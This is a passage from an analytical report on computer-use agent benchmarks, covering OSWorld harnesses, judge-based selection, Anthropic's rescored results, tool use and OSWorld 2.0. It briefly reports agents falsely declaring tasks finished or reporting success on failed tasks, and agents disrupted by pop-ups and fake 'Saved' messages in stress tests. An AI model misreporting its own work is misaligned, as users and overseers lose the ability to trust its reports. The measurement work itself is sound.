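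Song and colleagues also say that code made the agent more efficient. CoAct-1 averaged 10.2 steps on the tasks it passed, compared with 15.2 for GTA1. But CoAct-1's click-only version averaged 11.2, so code explains only a small part of that difference, unless the extra tasks that code made possible were unusually long.

### Planning ahead

Agent S2.5 had the highest o3 score on the leaderboard. Song and colleagues describe it as a planner that sets subgoals for other components to carry out, with separate specialized components for locating text, images and structured elements. The agent revises its plan after every subgoal so it can recover when the screen changes.

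Simular's later work casts doubt on the value of a separate planning level. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) started with the earlier Agent S2, in which a "manager" model plans and a "worker" model acts. Agent S2 scored 48.8% with GPT-5. When they removed the manager and let the worker revise its own plan at any time, the score rose to 57.9% and the average time per task fell from 39 minutes to 19. They suggest that recent models can keep track of a short plan without help, and that a manager's subgoals can become outdated while the worker is still following them.

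The next version, Agent S3, adds a coding agent. On each turn GPT-5 can either act on the screen or pass a job to the coding agent, which returns a summary of its work and a list of things to check. GPT-5 must check the result on screen before reporting that the task is done. Agent S3 averaged 62.6% over ten runs.

Removing the manager added 9.1 points, and adding code contributed another 4.7. The gain from code was about half of what it was in CoAct-1, possibly because GPT-5 was already better at using the screen. Neither figure isolates the effect of Agent S2's reflection stage.

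### Ten attempts and a judge

Agent S3 reached 69.9% by attempting each task ten times and submitting one result. Comparing ten recordings of an agent at work is hard for both people and models, because most of what appears in the screenshots is irrelevant to the task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues therefore convert each recording into a short account of what changed.

The harness first runs the agent ten times from the same starting state. For every action, a model compares the screenshot before it with one taken three seconds after, and describes what the action did. For clicks, the model also gets a marker showing where the click landed and an enlarged view of that spot, because a click can miss a button such as Save without the agent detecting it. The judge then reads all ten descriptions together, with the first and last screenshot of each attempt, and chooses one attempt.

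The improvement depended on comparing the attempts with each other. The weaker GPT-5 Mini averaged 49.8% on single attempts and reached 60.2% when this judge chose among them. It reached only 50.4% when a judge marked each attempt separately out of five and took the highest. The written accounts also helped, since the comparing judge scored 56.0% when it had only screenshots.

GPT-5's results allow a closer look at how good the judge is. On 159 of the 361 tasks, some of the ten attempts succeeded and others failed, and there the judge chose a successful one 78.4% of the time. The overall score then implies that about 128 other tasks succeeded on every attempt:

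0.699 × 361 − 0.784 × 159 ≈ 128

Single attempts succeeded 62.6% of the time on average, so picking an attempt at random on the 159 mixed tasks would have been right about 62% of the time. The judge did clearly better than chance, but it picked a failed attempt in roughly a fifth of the cases where a successful one was available.

The researchers inspected the judge's 35 apparent mistakes and concluded that OSWorld's script was wrong in most of them, which would raise the judge's accuracy to 92.8%. That figure is probably too high, because they rechecked only the choices that the script had rejected, and some of the choices it accepted may have been wrong too.

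The judge may choose well partly because its prompt is tailored to this kind of benchmark. The prompt includes rules about preserving a spreadsheet's layout and closing Chrome's settings tab. It also tells the judge to prefer an attempt that declares the task impossible if no other attempt satisfies the request, which is sensible when some tasks are impossible by design. But the method also helps on other benchmarks. With three attempts instead of one, GPT-5 gained 6.4 points on WindowsAgentArena and 3.5 on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks.

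More attempts bring diminishing returns. Four attempts with GPT-5 scored 66.5% in one test and 68.0% in another, so more than half the gain came from the first three extra attempts. Mixing models can help. Ten attempts split between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.6%. But adding weaker models can hurt. When four different models made one attempt each, at least one succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, the highest share of any combination tested, yet the attempts the judge chose scored only 68.4%.

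The method works better for a benchmark than for many customers. A single attempt cost $0.72 per task on average, so ten cost over $7, excluding the judge. The attempts also have to be independent. A company can copy a virtual machine ten times, but ten agents that share one mailbox or shopping cart will interfere with each other, and choosing the best attempt doesn't undo emails the other agents have already sent.

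### What more steps buy

Yutori's listing includes several systems at three step budgets.

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, native run | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, native run | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| o3, native run | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| o3 in Agent S2.5 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| CoAct-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |

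Every system scored considerably higher with 50 steps than with 15, because the extra steps leave room for wrong turns, slow programs and checking. Few tasks need more than 50 actions, so raising the limit to 100 mainly helps agents that are still recovering from errors.

Sonnet 4's small decline is almost certainly noise, because an agent that finishes a task in 40 steps should do so under either limit, unless knowing the limit changes how it behaves. Sonnet 4.5's gain of 4.8 points when the limit rises from 50 to 100 steps is also uncertain, because each score comes from a single run and the standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points if the scores are treated as independent.

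Extra steps did not make up for o3's poor grounding. With the grounding model Jedi, o3 scored 42.4% in 15 steps, nearly twice its score alone in 100 steps.

The amount of work in a step also varies. In a native run, a step may be one click, whereas in Agent S3 a single step can start up to 20 rounds of coding. The agents in two entries labeled "100 steps" may therefore have had very different amounts of time and computation.

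### Whether harness gains shrink as models improve

In the table, better models seem to gain less from a harness. The best single-attempt harness on the leaderboard added 33.0 points to o3 but only 9.4 to Sonnet 4.6, whose native score was three times o3's.

Part of that decline is unavoidable, because a model that already scores 72% can't gain the 33 points that o3 did. The share of failures that a harness eliminates is a fairer measure. For o3, failures fell from 77.0% to 44.0% of tasks, a reduction of 43%. For Sonnet 4.6, they fell from 27.9% to 18.5%, a reduction of 34%. The difference between the models is much smaller on this measure. It would disappear if no agent could pass the roughly 10% of tasks in which Epoch AI found serious errors, because the harnesses would then have eliminated 49% of o3's avoidable failures and 53% of Sonnet 4.6's. That assumption is too strong, but the calculation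 shows that raw point gains are weak evidence about whether harnesses help stronger models less.

The two harnesses also differ in that Agent S2.5 couldn't run code, while Pointer's agent can. That alone might explain the 9.4 points that Pointer added to Sonnet 4.6, since code execution added 4.7 points in Agent S3 and about ten in CoAct-1. Without an ablation of Pointer's agent, nobody can separate the effect of code from that of the rest of its design. Pointer's announcement, reposted on Backlist, also gives a score of 83.6% with Claude Opus 4.7, but the official results contain no native run of that model to compare it with.

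A better test applies one harness to several models, and the results of doing so are mixed. Allowing ten attempts and adding a judge raised GPT-5 Mini's score by 10.4 points and the stronger GPT-5's by 7.3, but eliminated about a fifth of the failures for each model. Jedi helped the stronger model more, with o3 gaining 28 points and GPT-4o gaining 22 on the original tasks. Accurate clicking helps more when the model planning the actions knows what to click. How much a harness helps seems to depend on which abilities the model lacks, and the model's overall strength only roughly predicts that.

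Changing the harness has also raised scores on harder tasks. *StateAct* (2026), a harness that favours code over screenshots, raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 20.6% to 26.9% on OSWorld 2.0, which has much longer tasks.

The leaderboard probably exaggerates these gains somewhat, because teams submit their best systems and have little reason to submit a harness that made no difference. Most entries are single runs, so their listed standard deviation of 0.0 doesn't reflect how much scores vary between runs. Agent S3's ten runs with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that variation, a team that tried five equally good versions and submitted the highest score would gain about 1.7 points on average from luck alone. That is far too little to account for Pointer's lead over the native run. Months of adjusting prompts to a public set of tasks could add more, but the effect can't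 be measured from the leaderboard.

New models have tended to catch up with the best harnesses within months. Agent S3's score of 72.6%, from ten attempts by two models, entered the leaderboard in December 2025. By March 2026, Sonnet 4.6 had scored 72.1% in one native attempt. Pointer scored 83.6% with Opus 4.7 in May, and Claude Opus 5 reached 83.4% natively in August.

Developers are also building harness features into their standard tools. OpenAI's guide to computer use recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate the screen by writing code, which can combine many actions in one call, and presents the older click tool as an alternative. A native run with that setup would already have one of the main advantages that Pointer's agent had over Sonnet 4.6 alone, so a smaller gain from the next harness wouldn't necessarily mean that agent software no longer mattered.

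## Anthropic's revised test setup: the same models scored again

Fixing a developer's standard tools can raise a score as much as adding a new harness. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the document describing the model and its tests), Anthropic disclosed two changes to how it runs OSWorld. It fixed a bug that appeared when the model used the zoom tool with batched actions, and it raised the model's output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Anthropic then retested older models and found it had been "underreporting OSWorld performance across our model families".

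The revised runs used the benchmark's 361 tasks, a 1080p screen and a limit of 100 steps. Anthropic set the models to maximum reasoning effort and averaged five runs.

| Model | Old setup | Revised setup | Gain in points | Share of failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 78.5% | 6.0 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 82.8% | 4.8 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.6% | 85.4% | 5.8 | 28% |

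The system card gives the new score for Opus 4.7, and Chavez's *Claude Opus 4.8 Release, Benchmarks And More* gives the old one. Steel.dev gives both scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to only a few organisations. Digital Applied gives the old score for Sonnet 4.6, and Vellum's *Claude Sonnet 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives the new one.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for these gains. If Claude's scores vary from run to run as much as Agent S3's did, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of

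√(1.5²/5 + 1.5²/5) ≈ 0.95 points

If the old scores came from single runs, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and the smallest gain would still be almost three times that.

Sonnet 4.6's official native score of 72.1%, from March, is within half a point of Anthropic's old figure. The official score may therefore understate the model's ability by about as much as the old figure did.

### Screenshots, zooming and coordinates

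A 1080p screen has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels. Some models can't take in an image that large, so software shrinks it first. In the system card for its Claude 5 models, Anthropic gives the image limits it applied on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of grounding. Images for Mythos Preview could be at most 1,568 pixels on the longer side and use at most 1,568 tokens. For the newer Mythos 5, the limits were 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens.

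The token limit turns out to be the tighter one for Mythos Preview. Tabbit reports that Opus 4.7, which has the same 2,576-pixel limit as Mythos 5, accepts about 3.75 million pixels in total. Spread over 4,784 tokens, that is roughly 784 pixels per token. At the same rate, 1,568 tokens cover about 1.23 million pixels, so a 1080p screenshot would have to shrink in each direction by a factor of

s = √(1.23 / 2.07) ≈ 0.77

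The scaled-down image is about 1,480 × 830 pixels. An icon 16 pixels wide shrinks to 12, and the thin strokes of small text start to merge, so a model may misread a digit in a spreadsheet cell.

Shrinking also changes every coordinate. If the centre of a Save button is at (1500, 600) on the real screen, it appears at (1155, 462) in the smaller picture. The model returns the second pair, and the harness has to divide both numbers by 0.77 before it moves the mouse. Without that step, the click would land 345 pixels too far left and 138 pixels too high.

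A zoom tool gives the model a close-up of one part of the screen. Suppose the close-up covers an area of 480 × 270 pixels whose top left corner is at (1200, 400), enlarged three times. The Save button then appears at (900, 600) in the close-up, and its true position is

(1200 + 900/3, 400 + 600/3) = (1500, 600)

Batched actions make this harder because the harness has to capture the close-up at the right point in the sequence. Anthropic doesn't explain what its bug did, but a close-up taken too early could, for example, miss a menu that had not opened yet.

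Anthropic describes a separate problem with image sizes on ScreenSpot-Pro. Its prompt gave each image's dimensions including the padding that software had added at the bottom and right, which occasionally confused Mythos 5 when it found the same image in its files at another size. Anthropic changed the prompt to give the dimensions without padding and reran all the earlier models.

ScreenSpot-Pro scores also suggest how much a closer look can help. In each of its 1,581 tasks, the model must find one element in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software, and the average target fills less than 0.1% of the screen. Mythos Preview scored 79.3% without tools and 93.0% when it could crop the picture and run Python. Mythos 5, which received larger pictures, went from 87.3% to 90.7%. Mythos Preview thus gained four times as much as its successor and overtook it. Cropping probably restored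 detail that shrinking had removed, although Python may have helped in other ways, such as by locating a button's edges.

Lost detail is a weaker explanation for Opus 4.7's 4.8-point gain on OSWorld, because that model accepts pictures larger than a 1080p screen and so could have received every pixel all along. Enlarging a button may help even when no detail is missing, because the model has more tokens to represent it. The higher output limit may also account for much of the gain.

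### Turns that end before the action

A model's thinking and its next action both count towards the output limit. If the model reaches the limit while still thinking, it never sends the action. Depending on the harness, it then loses either that step or the whole task.

The old limit of 16,000 tokens allows about 12,000 English words, far more than most clicks require. But at maximum effort a model may reason at great length about an ambiguous instruction or work through a column of figures in its head. Even a small risk on each turn adds up over a task. If each turn has a chance q of hitting the limit, the chance that it happens at least once in n turns is

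1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a model has a 0.5% risk of hitting the limit on each turn, its risk of hitting it at least once in 20 turns is about 9.5%. These numbers are only an illustration, since Anthropic has not published how often its models hit the limit on OSWorld.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 ran out of output before answering in roughly 9 to 15% of attempts at OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents, and Anthropic counted those attempts as wrong. But on GDP.pdf, which tests how well models read professional documents, raising the output limit to 128,000 tokens improved scores only slightly.

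A company that builds its own agent on Claude sets this limit itself. If it sets it low to control costs, it may recreate the problem and blame the model.

### How much of each new model's gain came from the setup

Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in the revised setup. That is 5.4 points above Opus 4.7's old score but only 0.6 above its new one:

83.4 − 78.0 = (82.8 − 78.0) + (83.4 − 82.8) = 4.8 + 0.6

Chavez lists the gain as 5.4 points and warns that part of it comes from the updated harness. The rescored figure for Opus 4.7 implies that the new setup accounts for nearly 90% of the gain. The remaining 0.6 points are less than one standard error.

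The same comparison is possible for two other pairs of models.

| New model | Score | Earlier model | Lead over its old score | Lead over its new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Opus 4.7 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.2% | Sonnet 4.6 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.0% | Mythos Preview | 5.4 | −0.4 |

Sonnet 5's lead of 2.7 points is nearly three standard errors, so it is probably real. Mythos 5 loses its lead, because the rescored figure for the older Mythos Preview, printed in R&D World (2026), is slightly higher.

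These figures compare the models only in the revised setup. Anthropic has not published a score for Opus 4.8 in the old one. If Opus 4.8 tends to write longer turns than Opus 4.7, the old limit would have lowered its score more, possibly below that of Opus 4.7.

The revision also changed how Claude compares with other companies' models. The Opus 4.8 system card lists published scores of 78.7% for GPT-5.5 and 78.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opus 4.7's old score was slightly below both, and its new score is more than four points above both, though none of the three models had changed. OpenAI's and Google's test setups may also have faults that lower their models' scores.

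Leaderboards that mix old and new scores can be even more misleading. Steel.dev lists Sonnet 4.6 at 78.5% and the more expensive Opus 4.6 at 72.7%, and explains in its notes that only the Sonnet score comes from the revised setup. Someone who skips the notes would conclude that the cheaper model is almost six points better. In the old setup, Opus 4.6 was 0.2 points ahead.

### Against the best outside harness

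The new scores also narrow the lead of Pointer's agent. Its 81.5% with Sonnet 4.6 was 9.0 points above Anthropic's old score but is 3.0 points above the new one. With Opus 4.7, the 83.6% reported on Backlist was 5.6 points above the old score and is 0.8 points above the new one.

Anthropic's two changes closed two thirds of the gap for Sonnet 4.6 and about 86% of it for Opus 4.7. The remaining 0.8-point gap could easily be luck, and even the 3.0-point gap is less than two standard errors if Pointer's score comes from a single run. Much of what Pointer's agent seemed to add to Sonnet 4.6 on the leaderboard may reflect a low native score.

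Pointer's agent may succeed on many of the same tasks because it can run code, not merely because it works around Anthropic's bug. If it also had a low output limit or relied on the faulty zoom tool, the same repairs could raise its score and restore some of its lead.

### Separating the two changes

Anthropic published scores with neither change and with both. To separate their effects, it would need to run the models with only the zoom fix and again with only the higher limit. It could also compare the two setups at low reasoning effort, where turns are shorter and the old limit should rarely matter, so any gain would probably come from the zoom fix. Anthropic's system card charts the revised scores from low to maximum effort but has no matching chart for the old setup.

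The higher limit probably matters less to customers who keep the default effort setting. Opus 4.8 defaults to high effort, below the maximum Anthropic used for the benchmark, so fewer turns should come close to 16,000 tokens.

Outside researchers can't easily run these tests themselves. When Steel.dev checked in October 2026, it could not confirm that Anthropic's full harness was available. Tabbit notes that the release page for Opus 4.7 omits the tool definitions and the number of runs, among other details.

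Still, two comparisons suggest that the revised scores are not greatly inflated. Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, scored 86.0% on the official leaderboard, one point more than Anthropic reported. On OSWorld 2.0, Steel.dev lists a partial score for Opus 4.8 of 55.7% in Anthropic's run and 54.8% in a run by the benchmark's creators.

Anthropic has since found another fault, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Its software for GDP.pdf had been truncating PDFs longer than 100 pages. Mythos 5's score without tools rose from 72.7% in June to 81.8% in July, mostly because Anthropic fixed this, though the higher output limit probably helped a little. With tools, the score barely changed, from 87.6% to 87.3%, presumably because the model could already open the whole file itself.

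Developers have more reason to look for bugs that lower their scores than for bugs that raise them, so repairs of this kind will tend to push scores up. There are exceptions, such as when Anthropic also replaced the grader for one of its in-house finance tests with a stricter one.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports results on OSWorld 2.0 instead of the older benchmark. In Anthropic's runs on OSWorld 2.0, Opus 5 scored 70.6%, about 15 points more than Opus 4.8. On the older tasks, Opus 5 appears not to have improved, because its official score of 83.4% is the same as Opus 4.8's score in Anthropic's own run.

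## Clicks, code and tools: OSWorld-MCP and Deskif-Bench

A better zoom tool helps an agent find buttons on the screen, but an agent can often change a document without using any. It can run a script that edits the file or call a *tool*, a ready-made command that the application or an add-on provides.

Many tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A program called an MCP server gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result as text.

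### One column, three routes

One task in *OSWorld-MCP* asks the agent to copy a spreadsheet's "Revenue" column, with its header, to a new sheet named "Sheet2".

An agent that clicks might need seven turns. It clicks the letter above the column, presses Ctrl+C, clicks the plus sign beside the sheet tabs, presses Ctrl+V and then Ctrl+S, confirms the current file format in a dialog box, and reports that it has finished. The first click is the riskiest because the next column is close. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to select the right column. The new sheet could also get the wrong name, since LibreOffice names it Sheet2 only if 2 is the next free number.

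With a script, three turns may be enough: one to read the headers, one to create the sheet and copy the cells, and one to finish. Grounding doesn't matter, because the script searches for the word "Revenue" instead of a place on the screen. But LibreOffice may still have the old version open, and saving from that window later can overwrite the script's work. When they save a workbook, some Python libraries also drop shapes they can't read.

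With tools, the task could also take three turns: copy the cells, save and finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro took nine. It called the copying tool four times with identical inputs, requested the workbook's details once and switched between sheets three times before it finished. The repetition did no harm because each copy overwrote the last, but four successful calls to a slide-duplicating tool would leave four extra slides. Wrong inputs are harder to notice. The agent asked the tool to copy cells A1 to A20. If the column had continued to row 30, the tool could have left out ten rows and still reported success.

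### How OSWorld-MCP built and tested its tools

The researchers had OpenAI's o3 write code for every OSWorld task. They kept the 72 programs that worked and had o3 turn each one into a tool, then added 192 tools from existing MCP servers. At least two experienced reviewers examined each tool, rejecting duplicates and tools that suited only one task. That left 158 tools, including 25 distractors, for seven applications. GIMP and Thunderbird have no tools of their own.

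Many of the tools began as solutions to OSWorld's tasks, so they fit those tasks unusually well. One tool fills blank cells with the value from the cell above, which is exactly what a user asks for in one of the tasks Epoch AI examined. A company's tools are unlikely to match its employees' requests so closely.

At each step, the agent looks at the screen and chooses either a tool or one of 11 basic actions, such as clicking, typing and waiting. The researchers give it only the tools relevant to the application in use. When they instead gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools, its score with a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%.

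The scores below are averages of three runs on 361 tasks, with up to 50 steps. The last column gives the share of the agent's successes in which it used a tool, counting only tasks where a tool can save effort.

| Model | Clicks only | Clicks and tools | Gain in points | Successes with a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 | 75% |
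| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 | 79% |
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 | 86% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 | 83% |
| o3 in Agent S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 2.4 | 67% |

Tools added 12.4 points to o3's score when it had to locate its own click targets, but only 2.4 inside Agent S2.5, where a separate model locates them. This suggests that tools help o3 mainly by replacing clicks it would have missed. They also shortened its runs from an average of 45 steps to 32.

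*OSWorld-MCP* gives Claude Sonnet 4 the highest "tool invocation rate", at only 36.3%, and concludes that models use tools too little. But the formula for this rate is

(nₜ + n₉) / (Nₜ + N₉)

where nₜ is the number of tasks that the agent completed with a tool where tools help, n₉ is the number that it completed without one where they don't, and Nₜ and N₉ are the total numbers of tasks in the two groups. Every failure lowers the rate, so it can never exceed the success rate, which was 43.3% for Claude. Where tools help, Claude completed 42.4% of the tasks, and 35.3% with a tool, so it used one in about five out of six successes. The formula also weakens the finding that models with higher tool rates score better, because each success with the right choice of route raises both figures.

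Combining tools was much harder. On tasks that need four rounds of tool calls, Claude Sonnet 4 completed none by clicking alone and 16.7% when it also had tools. That is one in six, so there may be very few of these tasks. Each extra call is another chance to choose the wrong tool or input, and a mistake in one call can cause the next to fail.

### Later models and unused tools

The benchmark's website, *OSWorld-MCP Benchmark Leaderboard* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), lists only the models from the original tests. *ToolCUA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for newer models on the 333 tasks that can be completed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 48.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.1%, compared with 43.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.

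Hu and colleagues also report that adding tools lowered most models' scores, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 61.9% to 48.4%. But the click-only scores for the Claude models came from official OSWorld runs in a different harness, so tools may explain little of the drop. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.2 points in this comparison, but gained 3.2 points from tools when *OSWorld-MCP* tested it with and without them in the same harness.

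*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same harness to compare two versions of a small Qwen model, only one of which reasons before it acts. Over five runs of 309 tasks, tools raised the reasoning version's score from 30.5% to 34.5% and lowered the other's from 25.4% to 19.5%. The version without reasoning more often reported success on tasks it had failed, and it sometimes called tools that didn't exist.

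Even the reasoning version called a tool on only 55 tasks, about a quarter of those where one was available. It never used a tool in the media player VLC, although 16 of the 17 VLC tasks had one. Its VLC score still rose from 24.7% to 40.0%. That rise accounts for about a fifth of its overall gain and must be due to the longer prompt or luck.

Rewarding a model for using tools doesn't necessarily teach it to use them well. When Fan and colleagues did this, the model used spreadsheet tools about ten times as often, but its accuracy on new tasks did not improve. Hu and colleagues had more success with 10,000 example runs that mixed clicks and tools, followed by practice. Their small model scored 42.9% with clicks alone and 46.8% with both. Some of the practice tasks came from OSWorld, so the multi-application tasks they held back from practice are a fairer test. The model scored 23.9% on those,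 up from 9.8% before any of this training.

An agent may also ignore the interface its developer intended it to use. In a test on one software task, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that only 6 of 21 runs relied exclusively on the MCP tools attached to the agent.

Stronger models still use the screen when they have an alternative. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), where agents could use both the screen and the command line, GPT-6 Astra scored highest of four models and also made a larger share of its calls through the screen than the others did. It used about half of its calls to look at the screen and another 23% to act on it. These figures somewhat overstate the screen's role, because a single command-line call can contain many operations.

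### Missing commands

*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes directly on 440 desktop tasks, with the same goals, starting states and final-state checks for both. Some agents could use only the mouse and keyboard. Others could change documents only through text commands. These commands came from a system described in *CLI-Anything* (Yang, Fan and Huang, 2026) that adds them to existing applications.

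GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks by clicking but only 24.3% with commands. On spreadsheets, it scored 61.1% by clicking and zero with commands. The stronger GPT-5.5 did best with commands, at 48.2%, but this was still lower than GPT-5.4's score by clicking.

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 of GPT-5.5's failures and attributed 94% to commands that were missing or did not work as described. After they repaired the set of commands, GPT-5.5's score rose to 69.3%. They used the checking scripts to decide what to add, so this score is closer to an upper limit than to what a customer could expect. Among the failures examined for agents that clicked, 61% involved the wrong sequence of operations, and the rest involved trouble finding the right control.

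### Deskif-Bench: the same tasks in older software

Developers can also unintentionally make an application easier for agents to use. Wu, Tao and Guo (2026), in *A Decade in a Day*, tested this with Deskif-Bench, a set of 255 tasks released in October 2026 and covering six programs: LibreOffice Writer and Impress, the drawing program Inkscape, the 3D program Blender, the mapping program QGIS and the engineering design program FreeCAD.

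The researchers ran each task in four releases of its program, keeping the model, harness, time limit and final-state check the same. They included only tasks that were possible in all four releases. The agents wrote scripts that called the program's functions instead of clicking, so the results reflect changes in the scripting interface, not in menus and buttons. An agent had three attempts at each task and passed if any succeeded, which makes the scores higher than those from single attempts.

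Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six programs. The largest gain was in QGIS, where Haiku rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek from 41% to 69%. In Impress, Haiku rose from 33% to 52% and DeepSeek from 40% to 58%. Haiku's gain in QGIS is about 17 of 54 tasks, which is too large to attribute to chance. The smaller gains are less certain individually, but all 12 comparisons are unlikely to have improved by chance.

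One QGIS task is to make a map that colours countries by GDP in equal intervals. In version 3.10, the agent had to build eleven intervals through a long series of poorly documented calls, and it failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. In version 3.44, which has a function that creates all the intervals from a single width, the same agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to newer releases that offer more operations matching what users want and make functions easier to find and understand. In QGIS, for example, the toolbox grew from 272 operations to 440, and descriptions grew by 20% on average.

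The two models seem to have benefited differently. On QGIS tasks that they passed in every release, Haiku needed 30% fewer operations but spent just as many turns exploring the interface. DeepSeek spent 31% fewer turns exploring but used slightly more operations. These figures exclude tasks that went from failure to success, so they are only indirect evidence of what caused the gains. Familiarity may also have contributed, if the models had seen more examples from some releases than from others.

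Unlike a clearer interface, more documentation did not generally improve scores. In a wider test with eight programs, three of four models scored slightly lower when given the official manuals and told to consult them when unsure. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 77.4% to 75.5%.

Another weakness in all the QGIS releases is that some settings are easy to change but hard to read back. For example, one function sets the angle of a fill pattern, but none reports the current angle. An agent that can't easily check its work may assume a task succeeded just because the command ran.

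Wu and colleagues therefore built a system that generates new commands from a program's existing functions and, where possible, pairs each command that changes a setting with one that reads that setting. On 368 tasks, DeepSeek scored 68.5% with the original functions and 72.3% with the new commands, which used about a quarter as many tokens. When the researchers told it not to use the reading commands, DeepSeek's score fell to 60.3% overall and by 30 points in spreadsheets.

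### Pop-ups, screen changes and false confirmations

Changes in the visible interface can be just as disruptive. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added nine kinds of disturbance to OSWorld's tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for computer use, normally completed 24.2% of the tasks. Its score fell to 10.3% with pop-ups, 11.7% with a changed screen resolution and 10.5% with an unexpected login check. Marks drawn on the screen lowered it only to 23.3%.

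The model sometimes clicked on a pop-up even when the button it needed was in full view. Its clicks could also miss their targets after the resolution changed. It had at most 15 steps per task, so even a brief distraction used up a large share of them. Stronger models with more steps would probably be affected less.

Newer models still struggle when a website doesn't work properly. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks twice, once on a normal website and once with a problem that a competent user could work around. Examples include a hidden button, a slow response and a "Saved" message when the site has saved nothing. On average, six agents scored 22.9 points lower with the problem than without it. The best agent, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. People scored 10.0 points lower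 on their first attempt at a smaller set of 140 tasks.

In three quarters of the agents' failures on the altered sites, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. False confirmations caused the most trouble, and agents failed 70% of the runs that contained them. An agent can avoid this mistake by reloading the page to check, but that uses extra turns.

These six agents read the page as text. When Yin and colleagues tested three of the same models using only screenshots, the models scored 21 to 51 points lower on the normal websites. The harness also changed, so the gap isn't due to the screenshots alone. For agents that can read a page's structure, its appearance may matter less than how its developer built it. *Affora* (2026) found that agents coped well with large changes in visual style when the underlying structure stayed intact, but their success varied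 when the same controls came from different software libraries.

### Whether avoiding the screen counts as computer use

Some people care only about an agent's result, not how it gets there, so they think a benchmark that forbids code imposes a handicap no customer would choose. Yang and colleagues go further and argue that developers should redesign software around commands instead of building agents that imitate a person with a mouse. The repaired commands in Zhou and colleagues' test support this argument, as do the tokens saved by Wu and colleagues' generated commands.

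Others want to know what happens when software can be used only through its graphical interface. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), which tests command-line agents on phones, acknowledges that these agents can't reach functions available only through an app's screens or do inherently visual work such as image editing. Even on a desktop, Fan and colleagues found no applicable tool for about a quarter of their tasks.

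The disagreement therefore depends partly on how soon ordinary software will have good commands. The evidence so far is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' test, DeepSeek scored only 17.4% with commands from CLI-Anything, and missing commands caused nearly all its failures. Their own system covered far more functions but took 17 to 36 hours to generate each program's commands. It also needs each program to have functions that it can call from outside the application.

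A single OSWorld score doesn't show how well a model operates a desktop by clicking, because code can do much of the work in almost half of the tasks. The official results, as Yutori reproduces them, include a separate leaderboard for models that have neither a coding tool nor the accessibility tree, though these models can still type commands into a terminal window. For someone whose software can only be operated by clicking, GPT-5.4's 59.1% with direct code and shell commands forbidden is more relevant than GPT-5.5's 69.3% with repaired commands.

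## OSWorld 2.0: workflows that take a person more than an hour

Much of the work people would like to hand over to AI models takes more than a few minutes, uses several programs and depends on details scattered among emails, files and old records. XLANG Lab designed *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, to test this kind of work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as those in the first OSWorld. The median time is approximate because two annotators each gave a range for every task, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the lab combined the midpoints.

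A small team trained by the lab wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned the software from tutorials and manuals, and took ideas from online discussions and their own work. The lab also asked a language model for ideas, but these tended to be sequences of unrelated operations.

Many of the tasks use the benchmark's 31 self-hosted websites, which include imitations of Gmail, Slack and an online bank. Most have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, so that an agent doesn't look for its work on the real site after closing a tab. The benchmark's software loads each site's records before a task, and the grader reads them afterwards. Self-hosting avoids the redesigns and CAPTCHAs that broke tasks in the first OSWorld, although agents can still browse the public internet.

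Hosting the sites also lets the lab change a task while the agent is working. In ten tasks, an email or chat message with new requirements arrives partway through. In six tasks, including at least one of those ten, information is missing or contradictory and the agent should ask the user about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user in these six tasks and answers only from facts the lab has given it.

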